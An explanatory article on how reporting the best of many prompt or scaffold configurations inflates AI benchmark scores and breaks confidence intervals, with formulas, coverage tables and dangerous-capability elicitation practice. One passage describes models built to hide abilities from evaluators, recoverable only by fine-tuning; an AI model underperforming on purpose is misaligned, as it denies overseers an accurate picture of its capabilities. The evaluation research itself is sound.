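# Uncertainty for a capability score when the reported configuration was the best of many tried

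## Why does the best of many scores overstate performance?

A benchmark is a collection of questions or tasks, called items, for measuring what an AI model can do. The score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right, and it also depends on how the model is run. Evaluators write the prompt, decide how much randomness to allow in the answers and set a budget. For longer tasks such as fixing software bugs, they also supply a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. One full set of these choices is a configuration. A clumsy prompt can hide an ability the model has, so evaluators often try many configurations and report the best score.

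The best of many scores is too high on average. A configuration can score highest because it is better than the others or because the test items happened to suit it, and picking the top scorer selects for both. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse. It can occur without any training. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns social scientists that it arises even when a researcher compares a few prompts on one labelled dataset and keeps the prompt that agrees best with the labels.

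The overstatement is often small, but the differences people care about are often small too. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, when its leaderboard had 173 entries. Three of the top seven were the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus, in different scaffolds. The two leaders tied at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that luck in the selection accounts for 0.9 points of that score. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

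### Scores, standard errors and intervals

The score matrix is a table of results with one row per item and one column per configuration, with a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure. A configuration's observed score is the average of its column. Its true score is the average it would reach on unlimited fresh items of the same kind, which cannot be observed directly. Xu and colleagues treat the rows as independent draws from one large population of tasks and let the results within a row depend on each other in any way. Independence is an idealisation (for example, the 500 SWE-bench tasks come from only 12 code repositories), but most of the theory starts from that assumption.

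The running example is a benchmark with 500 items and a configuration whose true accuracy is 60%. The configuration's observed score might be 58% on one set of 500 items and 63% on another set of the same kind. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For a percentage it is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true accuracy and N is the number of items, so here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 percentage points. Observed scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score about 95% of the time, so the ordinary 95% confidence interval is the observed score plus or minus 4.3 points. The percentage of such intervals that contain the true score is called their coverage, and it is about 95% provided that the evaluator chose the configuration before seeing any results.

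A bootstrap estimates the standard error by resampling the data many times. Each resample consists of 500 rows drawn at random from the score matrix, with each row put back before the next draw, so some items appear several times and others not at all. The score is computed on each of a few thousand resamples. These scores scatter around the observed score roughly as observed scores scatter around the true one, so their spread estimates the standard error. Drawing whole rows keeps all configurations' results on an item together, which matters when a question involves several configurations.

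### Why the highest score runs high

Suppose ten configurations all have a true accuracy of 60%. Each observed score averages 60% and falls below that about as often as it rises above. The highest of the ten falls below 60% only when all ten do, so it averages more than 60%.

The argument does not need ties. Let A be the configuration with the highest true score. The reported maximum can never be lower than A's observed score, because A is one of the candidates. A's observed score averages out to A's true score. So the reported maximum averages at least the highest true score, and strictly more if any rival ever overtakes A by luck. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of convex functions, of which the maximum is one:

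E[max(m₁, …, m_K)] ≥ max(E[m₁], …, E[m_K])

Here m₁ to m_K are the observed scores of K configurations, and E is the average over fresh sets of items. The inequality is not specific to language models. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, use it for tuning machine-learning models, and Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, use it for online experiments that compare several versions of a product.

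The winner is the configuration with the highest observed score. Because the evaluator chose it on that score, its observed score exceeds its true score on average, and selection bias is that average excess. The bias is at least as large as the gap in Jensen's inequality, because the winner is sometimes not A, the configuration with the highest true score. In those cases the winner's true score is lower than A's.

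According to Tsamardinos and colleagues, the size of the overstatement depends on the number of configurations, the number of items, the similarity between configurations, and the gap between the best configuration and the rest.

### The number of configurations and their similarity

When all K configurations have the same true score, and every pair of them has the same correlation r, the bias has a simple formula:

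bias = standard error × √(1 − r) × a(K)

The factor a(K) is the expected value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It equals K∫xφ(x)Φ(x)^(K−1)dx, where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of it lying below x. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the expected distance between the largest and smallest draws. Because the curve is symmetric, a(K) is half that distance, which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100. The factor grows more slowly as K increases, so going from 50 configurations to 100 adds much less overstatement than going from one to ten.

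The correlation r measures how much two configurations tend to succeed and fail on the same items. It is 0 if success with one configuration doesn't help predict success with the other, and 1 if both succeed and fail on exactly the same items. It is usually well above 0, because an item that is hard under one configuration tends to be hard under another.

To see where √(1 − r) comes from, split the luck of each configuration into two parts. One part is common to all of them: this set of items was a bit easier than usual, say, and every score went up. The other part belongs to one configuration alone. In units of the standard error, the luck of configuration i is

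√r × (common luck) + √(1 − r) × (private luck of i)

where each kind of luck is an independent standard normal draw. The common part moves every score by the same amount. It has no influence on who wins, and it averages to zero. Only the private part is left to inflate the winner, and √(1 − r) is the factor on it. *The graph alignment problem* (2024), a work on matching up the nodes of two networks, uses this same split to bound the maximum of correlated normal variables. The result is old. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get the equally correlated case from the independent one.

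Suppose the running example has 50 configurations, all with a true accuracy of 60%. If they are independent, the bias is 2.2 × 2.25, or about 4.9 points, so the evaluator will report about 65% on average. At r = 0.8, the bias is 2.2 points. The table gives the bias in percentage points for other cases, all with 500 items and equal true scores.

| Configurations tried | a(K) | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
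|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

How similar the configurations are can affect the bias more than how many there are. A hundred configurations at r = 0.95 produce about as much bias as two independent ones. A later section covers the evidence on how similar real configurations are.

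Common luck exists only because the configurations face the same items. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured how sharing items affects the winner's excess score. They ran one small language model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) on 4,000 items of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They used eight configurations, with sampling randomness on or off, with or without worked examples in the prompt, and with or without step-by-step reasoning. They took each configuration's average over all 4,000 items as its true score. Then they drew small sets of items from the 4,000, picked the winner on each set, and repeated this 20,000 times. When all eight configurations faced the same 64 items, the winning score exceeded the best true score by 3.1 points on average. When each configuration instead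 got its own draw of eight items, for 64 in total, the excess was 18.9 points. Part of the increase comes from the larger standard error of a score on eight items, but that accounts for a factor of 2.8, and the observed factor is 6.1. Much of the rest comes from losing the common luck.

The formula also treats the scores as normally distributed, but an average of ones and zeros is only roughly normal. Viakhirev and colleagues compared the actual excess with what normal scores of the same variances and correlations would produce, over several hundred combinations of benchmark, number of candidates and number of items. The actual excess was typically 60% of the normal figure with a total budget of 16 items, and 96% with 1,024. At 500 shared items the normal formula should therefore be a fair guide, and any error will usually overstate the bias. The exception is accuracies very close to 0% or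 100%, where the distribution is lopsided and the error can go either way.

### The number of items

The bias scales with the standard error, so both shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Quadrupling the benchmark to 2,000 items cuts the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.1 and the bias for 50 independent configurations from 4.9 points to 2.5. Xu and colleagues likewise conclude that benchmark designers need about four times as many tasks to halve the winner's inflation.

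Measurements agree with this. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) reports tests of between 1 and 100 prompts on between 20 and 200 items, using two small language models and three text-classification tasks. The bias grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of items. It reached 8.8 points with 100 prompts and 100 items, on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Across the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined, the two largest estimated inflations for the leader, 3.9 and 3.1 points, were both on benchmarks of just 50 items. The smallest was 0.09 points, on a benchmark of 988. (These benchmarks differ in other ways too, so size is only part of the reason.)

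A larger benchmark reduces the bias in points but does not fix the confidence interval, because the standard error shrinks in the same proportion. For 50 tied, independent configurations, the bias is 2.25 standard errors whether the benchmark has 500 items or 50,000. An ordinary 95% interval extends only 1.96 standard errors below the observed score, so the average overstatement is larger than the distance from the score to the lower bound. At r = 0.8, the bias is about one standard error, or half that distance. An interval that ignores the selection therefore misses the true score too often at any benchmark size.

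### The gaps between true scores

So far we have assumed that all the configurations have the same true accuracy, which is close to the worst case. Suppose instead that one of the 50 has a true accuracy of 75% and the other 49 have 60%. The highest score among the 49 will usually be around 65%. The best configuration, with a standard error of about two points, will almost never score that low. It wins practically every time, so choosing the winner is effectively the same as naming that configuration in advance, and the bias disappears.

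With two independent configurations, we can calculate exactly how the bias shrinks as the gap between their true scores grows. In the running example, the bias is 1.2 points when they are tied, 0.8 when one is truly 3 points better, 0.3 at a gap of 5 points, and less than 0.01 at a gap of 10. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, simulated a decision-maker choosing among uncertain alternatives and also found that the expected disappointment was smaller when the true values were further apart.

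Real configurations are seldom either tied or led by one runaway. More often their true scores are scattered, and for that case *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) borrows a result from animal breeding. Let σ be the standard deviation of the observed scores across configurations, and let h² be the share of their variance that reflects real differences. If the true scores and the noise both follow bell curves, the bias is

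(1 − h²) × σ × a(K)

If the configurations have equal true scores, h² is 0 and the earlier formula applies. If the true scores of 50 independent configurations in the running example have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the same as the noise, h² is one half and the bias drops from 4.9 points to 3.5. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the bias is 2.0. The decline is gradual because several of the 50 usually have true scores near the top, and luck still affects which of them scores highest. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, noise inflated the winner's score by about 3.5 points over its own true score. The same noise would have inflated it by 5.2 points if all eight configurations had been tied in true score.

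The gaps also qualify the point about larger benchmarks, because a real difference of two points stays the same size as items are added, while the noise shrinks. Eventually the better configuration almost always scores highest, and the bias falls even as a multiple of the standard error. The bias stays at a constant multiple only when configurations are exactly or very nearly tied, but near ties are to be expected among fifty rewordings of a competent prompt.

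Most of the bias can disappear when entries tend to succeed on the same tasks and differ in true ability. For 173 independent entries with equal true ability, scoring about 79% on 500 tasks, the formula gives a bias of about 4.9 points. Xu and colleagues simulated leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores, a realistic spread of ability, and tasks that were hard or easy for every entry. The winner's score was too high by 1.4 points on average.

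## Which true score should the interval cover?

Before correcting a score for selection, the evaluator has to decide what the corrected number should estimate. When an evaluator tries several configurations and reports 63%, that number could stand for any of four quantities:

- the winner's true score, for the particular configuration that scored highest this time
- the search average, which is the average true score of whichever configuration wins, over many repetitions of the whole search on fresh items
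- the best candidate's true score, which is the highest true score among the configurations tried, whether or not that configuration won
- the ceiling, which is the highest true score that any configuration could reach, including ones nobody has tried

All four concern performance on fresh items, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). NIST uses benchmark accuracy to mean performance on the fixed questions in one benchmark. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also allow for luck in which questions the benchmark contains. An evaluator who cares only about those 500 questions has to correct only for randomness in the model's answers, and there is none if the model always gives the same answer to a given question.

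### An example with three configurations

Suppose an evaluator runs three configurations on 500 items. Their true accuracies are 62% for A, 60% for B and 58% for C, and each observed score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, A scores highest in about 70% of searches, B in 24% and C in 6%. The search average is then 0.70 × 62 + 0.24 × 60 + 0.06 × 58, or 61.3%, while the score the evaluator reports averages 62.6%.

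| | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's true score | 62% | 60% | 58% |
| Search average | 61.3% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Best candidate's true score | 62% | 62% | 62% |

Neither the winner's true score nor the search average can exceed the best candidate's true score. The winner's true score is above the search average when A wins and below it when B or C does.

The winner's true score and the search average require the same correction on average, because the search average is the winner's true score averaged over searches. They can still require different intervals. Suppose B wins and a corrected interval runs from 60.5% to 64.5%. It contains the search average and the best candidate's true score, but it misses B's true score. A method can therefore have 95% coverage for one quantity and less for another. Selection-conditional intervals, described in a later section, are designed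 to cover the true score of the configuration that won.

The quantity that matters depends on how the reader will use the number. A company about to deploy configuration B needs B's true score, because its customers will use B. Someone who builds a tool for tuning prompts needs the search average, which is how good the winners are on average, because the tool's users will run their own searches and get different winners. Xu and colleagues use a version of the search average to test their correction. They simulate 3,000 draws of a benchmark and compare the corrected winning scores with the selected model's average true ability.

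A risk assessor wants to know the ceiling, the most a capable person could get out of the model. If that person could find out which of the tried configurations is really best, then the best candidate's true score is the relevant one of the first three. It is only a minimum for the ceiling, because the person might also find something better that the evaluator never tried.

### Bias against the winner and bias against the best

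Berman and colleagues give names to two of these comparisons. The selective winner's curse is the reported score minus the selected option's true score, so its average is the selection bias. The global winner's curse is the reported score minus the true score of the best option. They also define regret, which is the true score lost by picking an option other than the best. The three are linked by an identity:

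selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret

In the example, the reported score averages 1.3 points above the winner's true score and 0.6 points above A's. The 0.7-point difference is the average loss from sometimes picking B or C.

A single correction can remove both biases only if the regret is zero. Subtracting 1.3 points makes the score right on average for the winner but 0.7 points too low for the best candidate. Subtracting 0.6 points makes the score right on average for the best candidate but 0.7 points too high for the winner.

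Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 participants, repeating each setting 20,000 times. They measured the gap between treatments with Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. One of the corrections they tested was cross-fitting, which splits the data in half, picks a winner on one half and scores it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. When the treatments were tied, cross-fitting removed bias best for both targets, the true score of the selected treatment and that of the truly best treatment. At d between 0.2 and 0.5, cross-fitting was still best for the selected treatment, but a bootstrap correction was better for the truly best one. At 0.8, the uncorrected score was good enough for every purpose.

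A different method is best for minimising regret. To pick the best option as often as possible, a decision-maker should use all the data for picking. Correcting the score afterwards does not change the choice. Suppose the only candidates are A and B, with independent errors. By Berman and colleagues' formula, choosing on all 500 items loses an average of 0.52 points of true accuracy, while choosing on half of them loses 0.65 points. Splitting the data therefore reduces bias in the reported score but leads to a slightly worse choice on average.

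These simulations are only a rough guide to benchmarks. Each participant received one treatment, whereas configurations are usually tested on the same items, so their chance errors are correlated. The gaps were also large for benchmarks, where a two-point gap at 60% accuracy is a d of about 0.04. A further simulation by Berman and colleagues is closer to benchmarks. It was calibrated to a commercial platform for testing web pages, with yes-or-no outcomes, 5,700 visitors, two to ten treatments and values of d between 0.04 and 0.08. Cross-fitting again had the least bias when there were few treatments. As the number grew, bootstrap corrections and shrinkage, which pulls every score towards the overall average, became competitive.

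### Choosing with the answers and choosing without them

Some AI systems choose among several attempts as part of their normal work. A coding agent might write five patches for a bug, run the project's own tests on each and submit the patch that passes the most. This does not cause selection bias, because the agent chooses without the benchmark's answers and would do the same for a real user. Its choosing is part of the configuration, and any gain is part of the capability measured. Selection bias arises when an evaluator chooses among configurations using scores from the benchmark's answer key, which a user with a new problem doesn't have.

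Pass@k is a common measure, defined in the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) as the proportion of tasks that the model solves at least once in k separate attempts. If every attempt at every task has an independent 30% chance of success, pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The 83% measures a different quantity from the 30% and is not an inflated version of it. Pass@5 has its own true score on fresh items, which an ordinary interval can cover.

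Whether pass@5 is the right measure depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a server usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked, so with five attempts they will succeed close to 83% of the time. Someone who has to pick one of five answers blindly will succeed 30% of the time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the US, the UK and Japan, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to combine attempts in a way that fits what they want to measure, and to document their choice. Selection bias comes back if an evaluator computes pass@5 for 50 configurations and reports the highest.

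### Tests for dangerous capabilities

In a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, a score that is too low may be a worse mistake than one that is too high, because a developer might release the model without adequate safeguards. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore search hard for configurations that bring out everything the model can do, a process they call elicitation.

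AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) describes elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training. The techniques include:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts
- tools such as a command line or internet access
- generating several responses and choosing the best
- scaffolds that let the model refine its work
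- several copies of the model that criticise one another

AISI cites research suggesting that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

The protocol is a checklist. Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against data leakage, where information from the test items gets into the development of the method. They fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and try every prompting technique that could help. They report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

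Thorough elicitation makes selection bias worse if it uses the same items as the reported score. The International Network warns that evaluators can underestimate a model by eliciting too little or misestimate it by overfitting. AISI's habit of recording negative results helps because an evaluator can't correct for discarded configurations without a record of them.

Other guidance puts more weight on avoiding underestimates. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommended giving the model the best available scaffolding and, ideally, doing as much elicitation as possible. It described its recommendations as informed guesses.

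Developers don't always report how hard they tried to elicit a model's best performance. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. At a minimum, a developer should report which versions of the model it tested, which safeguards were active and whether it tried to bypass them. It should also list its elicitation methods, including prompts, tools, scaffolds and whether it selected the best of several responses. For full credit, it should add how it designed the prompts, its sampling settings and its limits on time or tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

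McCaslin and colleagues ask for a suitable summary of the results, usually the mean or the maximum, with the number of runs and a confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty. They also ask for results under other test conditions, partly to discourage cherry-picking. Their checklist has no item for the number of configurations tried or for adjusting the interval for the choice among them. A developer could therefore satisfy every item on uncertainty with an interval calculated as if the winning configuration were the only one tried.

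One of their sample passages also doesn't say how the choice was made. The evaluators in it generate five responses to each question and select "the highest-scoring response." Readers need to know where that score comes from. If it comes from the answer key, the result is close to pass@5, but if it comes from a judge that a real user could also run, the selection is part of the system.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with this standard: those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, but none gave full details of elicitation. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for a virology test that appeared in all three.

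### Should evaluators correct danger scores downwards?

One reason to correct for selecting the best configuration is to reduce false alarms. Suppose a developer will add costly safeguards if a score passes 62%, and every configuration has a true accuracy of 60% on a 500-item test. A single configuration chosen in advance passes 62% by luck about 18% of the time. The best of 50 configurations, whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, passes a little over half the time. McCaslin and colleagues argue that good reporting should help governments and others avoid too much caution as well as too little.

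Uncorrected scores also distort comparisons between models. If an evaluator tries ten tied configurations on last year's model and 100 on this year's, again with a correlation of 0.8, the new model's score rises by about a point from the longer search alone, and someone tracking how fast a dangerous capability is growing would mistake that point for growth in the capability.

The case against correcting is that the known errors in the other direction are much larger. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, collected examples, which he described as cherry-picked:

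- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. (Stein-Perlman adds that the model was still not dangerous.)
- Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on some AI research tasks, where METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable.
- Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research ability went from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it allowed several attempts.

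The last example is partly a change of measure, like the move from one attempt to pass@5. Even so, these gaps are far larger than the selection bias in the running example, which was at most 5.5 points, for 100 independent, tied configurations. If a score may be 30 points too low, subtracting two points for selection bias seems to correct the wrong error.

There are two further arguments against correcting for selection. First, McCaslin and colleagues point out that a single dangerous output can do serious harm, so the maximum may deserve more weight than the mean. Second, a developer who wants to rule out a danger relies on the upper end of the interval, and selection raises that end, which errs on the side of caution.

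But selection bias makes a poor safety margin, because its size doesn't depend on how much of the model's ability the evaluator failed to draw out. An evaluator who tries one clumsy prompt may miss most of what the model can do, and has no selection bias to provide a margin. Someone who tries 100 good configurations probably misses less, but gets a large upward bias.

It is better to correct for selection and then make a separate, explicit allowance for incomplete elicitation. For a risk assessor, the corrected score should estimate the best candidate's true score, which in the example with A, B and C means subtracting 0.6 points. Subtracting 1.3 would understate what someone could achieve after learning that A is the best of the three.

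### The gap between the best tried and the best possible

No correction for selection measures how far the ceiling lies above the best configuration tried. Suppose a fourth configuration, D, has a true accuracy of 75%, but the evaluator never thinks of it. If the benchmark grows from 500 items to 50,000, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points and A wins practically every time. The winner's true score, the search average and the best candidate's true score all settle at 62%, and an ordinary interval extends less than half a point either side, even though D's true accuracy is 13 points higher.

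More items cannot close the gap between A and D, because the gap comes from a column missing from the score matrix. A bootstrap can't account for D either, because it resamples only the rows. Nor can an interval wide enough to cover every candidate at once, because D was never a candidate.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) showed how large this kind of gap can be in models built to hide abilities. Prompting was enough to recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning (training the model further) recovered it on a code-generation task. An evaluator who tried only prompts on that task could have had a very precise score and still missed the ability.

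A limited token budget can also make a score understate ability. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's own narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if performance is still rising when the evaluation stops. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found no plateau in performance.

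The ceiling also depends on who is using the model and when. AISI notes in its elicitation protocol that malicious actors differ in technical skill, expertise and computing power, so the highest score a lone amateur can reach may be well below what a government could get. AISI has also noted that the ceiling can rise after release, when outside developers build new agent frameworks or discover new elicitation methods.

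Evidence about the ceiling has to come from trying more, and different, configurations. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability as a curve over the compute a model may use, instead of a score at one budget. If the curve flattens, more compute of that kind probably won't help much. AISI saw this on HealthBench, a test of health-related answers, where every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. A flat curve doesn't show how much a better scaffold or fine-tuning would add.

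## How often does an interval that ignores the choice miss?

An evaluator who tries 50 configurations and reports the best score often puts an ordinary confidence interval around it. This interval is calculated from only the winner's column of the score matrix, so it would be the same if the evaluator had tried no other configurations. It is called the fixed-winner interval and has two common forms.

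The normal-approximation interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed score. The bootstrap interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the winner's resampled scores. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which presents software for large evaluations, describes this procedure with 1,000 resamples. With 500 items, the two intervals are almost the same. Evaluation software, such as the Inspect package documented in UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, commonly supplies both analytic and bootstrap standard errors.

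The normal-approximation interval can fail on a small benchmark even without selection. As *Position* (2025) points out, its width shrinks to zero as the score approaches 0% or 100%, so a model that gets all 20 items right would have an interval from 100% to 100%. Other formulas, such as the Wilson interval, fix this problem but don't correct for selection, because they also use only one column.

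### Two meanings of "conditional"

Some researchers call a fixed-winner interval conditional, meaning it takes the choice as given. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), for example, reports bootstrap bands that show variability "conditional on the representation and selected specification" and leave out the uncertainty from repeating the selection.

Statisticians who work on selection use the same word differently. They imagine repeating the whole search many times, keep only the repetitions in which configuration B won, and ask how often B's interval contains B's true score. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) uses the word this way and gives models with the best benchmark performance as one application.

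Overall coverage can hide how often an interval misses when a weaker candidate wins. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated a contest in which one candidate was truly four standard errors better than all the others, and put an ordinary 90% interval around the winner's score. The interval contained the winner's true value 85% of the time overall, 94% of the time when the best candidate won, and never when another candidate won. A weaker candidate needs a lot of luck to win such a contest, so its winning score is far above its true value.

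### Coverage when the configurations are equally good

Suppose K configurations have the same true score and independent, normally distributed errors. The winner is the one with the largest error. Its 95% interval contains the true score if that error lies between −1.96 and +1.96 standard errors.

The largest error is below +1.96 only if all K errors are. Each one is below it with probability 0.975, so all K are with probability 0.975^K. From this we subtract the cases in which all K errors are below −1.96, which have probability 0.025^K:

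coverage = 0.975^K − 0.025^K

An interval that ignores the choice contains the true score 95% of the time when only one configuration was tried. With two configurations, coverage is still 95%, but 4.9% of intervals lie entirely above the true score and only 0.06% entirely below it. Coverage then falls to 78% for 10 configurations, 28% for 50 and 8% for 100.

Similar configurations do much better. Using the earlier split into common and private luck, we can hold the common luck at some value z. The private parts are independent, so the same argument applies with shifted limits, and averaging over z gives

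coverage = ∫ φ(z) [Φ((1.96 − √r z)/√(1 − r))^K − Φ((−1.96 − √r z)/√(1 − r))^K] dz

where r is the correlation between any two configurations' scores. The table gives the coverage of a nominal 95% interval.

| Configurations tried | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 78% | 86% | 91% | 94% |
| 50 | 28% | 68% | 85% | 93% |
| 100 | 8% | 60% | 82% | 92% |

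In the running example, with 50 configurations at r = 0.8, the interval misses the true score 15% of the time instead of 5%. In nearly all of those misses, the interval is too high. An interval for a configuration chosen in advance would be too high 2.5% of the time, so selection makes this error about six times as common.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation whose results closely match the integral. Every configuration had the same true score on 500 items of varying difficulty. Coverage was 95.7% with one configuration and 49.3% with 50. The spread of difficulties implies a correlation of about 0.23, for which the integral gives 50% coverage with 50 configurations.

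The intervals were also wider than necessary. With 50 configurations, the reported standard error was 1.58 times the actual spread of the winning scores, because the highest of 50 scores varies less from one benchmark to the next than a single score does. The intervals missed because their centre was 4.3 points too high. Either widening them or moving them down would restore coverage, but moving them would require less width.

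### When more items help

The number of items doesn't appear in either coverage formula, because the bias and the standard error shrink at the same rate as items are added. With 50 tied, independent configurations, coverage is 28% whether there are 500 items or 50,000.

More items help if one configuration is better than the rest. Suppose that, of ten independent configurations, one has a true accuracy of 64% and the other nine have 60%. On 500 items, the interval covers the winner's true score about 83% of the time, compared with 78% if all ten were tied. On 2,000 items, the better configuration wins nearly every time, and coverage rises to about 94%.

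Neufeld and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied how much the candidates differed. The ordinary 90% interval covered the winner's true value less than 1% of the time when there were no true differences, 78% of the time with medium differences and 89% with strong ones.

### A controlled test from clinical prediction

The clearest test comes from medicine, where researchers use comorbidity indices to predict a patient's survival from their other illnesses. They often build several indices for a particular disease, keep the best and claim that it improves on a standard one, such as the Charlson index. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (Karim, 2026) tested how often the confidence interval for that improvement contains the true improvement when the analysis ignores the choice.

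Karim measured each index by its concordance, roughly the proportion of patient pairs that it ranks in the correct order of survival. The quantity of interest was the winner's true concordance minus that of a comparator index whose weights never changed.

The main experiment used simulated patients so that Karim could calculate the true answer. Each patient had 20 yes-or-no illness markers, six of which affected survival. Each candidate index was a survival model fitted to eight of the markers, and the number of candidates was 1, 5, 20 or 100. Karim repeated each setting 1,000 times and drew 500 bootstrap resamples each time.

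The models were scored on the same patients they were fitted to, so their scores would have been too high even without any selection. The standard correction estimates this excess by refitting the winning model on each resample and comparing its score there with its score on the original patients. It then moves the interval down by the average difference. This correction keeps the same winner in every resample, whereas Karim's alternative picks the winner again each time, so that it also accounts for the luck involved in that choice.

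The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for 150 patients and candidates of equal true quality.

| Candidates | Standard correction | Choice repeated in each resample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 89% | 94% |
| 20 | 78% | 92% |
| 100 | 70% | 91% |

Karim also simulated cases in which the new index was truly no better than the comparator. With 100 candidates, the standard correction led to a false claim of improvement about 30% of the time, against a nominal rate of 2.5%. Repeating the choice cut this to 7%, still almost three times the nominal rate.

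Adding patients did little to improve the standard correction. With 20 equally good candidates, coverage was 78% with 100 patients and 79% with 300. In a larger run, the remaining bias stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 standard errors as the number of patients grew from 600 to 2,000.

Karim then repeated the experiment with records from a US national health survey, using 4,000 people the models had not seen to establish the true concordances. With 20 candidates that differed naturally in quality, the standard correction's coverage rose from 89% with 150 patients to 96% with 1,200. With 20 candidates that Karim picked for being nearly equal, coverage fell from 89% to 84%. Repeating the choice gave coverage between 92% and 97% on the nearly equal set. The contrast between the two sets is good evidence that near ties, not small samples, cause the lasting failure.

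### What carries over to AI benchmarks

Karim's selection term has the same form as the bias formula for tied configurations, with the same a(K) and √(1 − r). It doesn't depend on anything specific to survival models, so the lasting failure near ties should also occur in benchmarks.

Karim's uncorrected bootstrap covered the truth only 38% of the time with one candidate and 1% with five, mostly because of the fitting. Those results do not carry over to benchmark prompts written without looking at the test items. Such prompts are not fitted to the items, so an ordinary interval for a single prompt has about 95% coverage before any choosing. The closest counterpart to the fixed-winner interval on a benchmark is Karim's standard correction, which removes the effect of fitting but leaves the effect of choosing. Rewriting prompts after seeing which test items failed, whether by hand or with an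 automatic tuner, reintroduces something like fitting.

The exact percentages don't carry over either, because they depend on how similar the candidates are and because Karim studied the difference between two scores rather than a single score.

### Comparing a tuned model with an untuned one

Similarity between configurations protects a single score much better than it protects a comparison. Suppose an evaluator tries K equally good configurations of one model and a single configuration of a rival that is exactly as good, all on the same items. Suppose also that the rival's score has the same correlation r with each of them. The tuned model's expected lead is the selection bias, which is proportional to √(1 − r). The standard error of the difference is √(2(1 − r)) times that of one score, because luck common to both models cancels. The similarity drops out of the ratio:

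expected false lead / standard error of the difference = a(K)/√2

For 50 configurations this is 1.6 standard errors, whatever the value of r. An ordinary 95% interval for the difference then lies entirely above zero 32% of the time, which would look like a significant win for the tuned model. This happens 14% of the time with 10 configurations and 40% with 100. In the running example at r = 0.8, selection lowers coverage from 95% to 85% for a single score and to 68% for this comparison.

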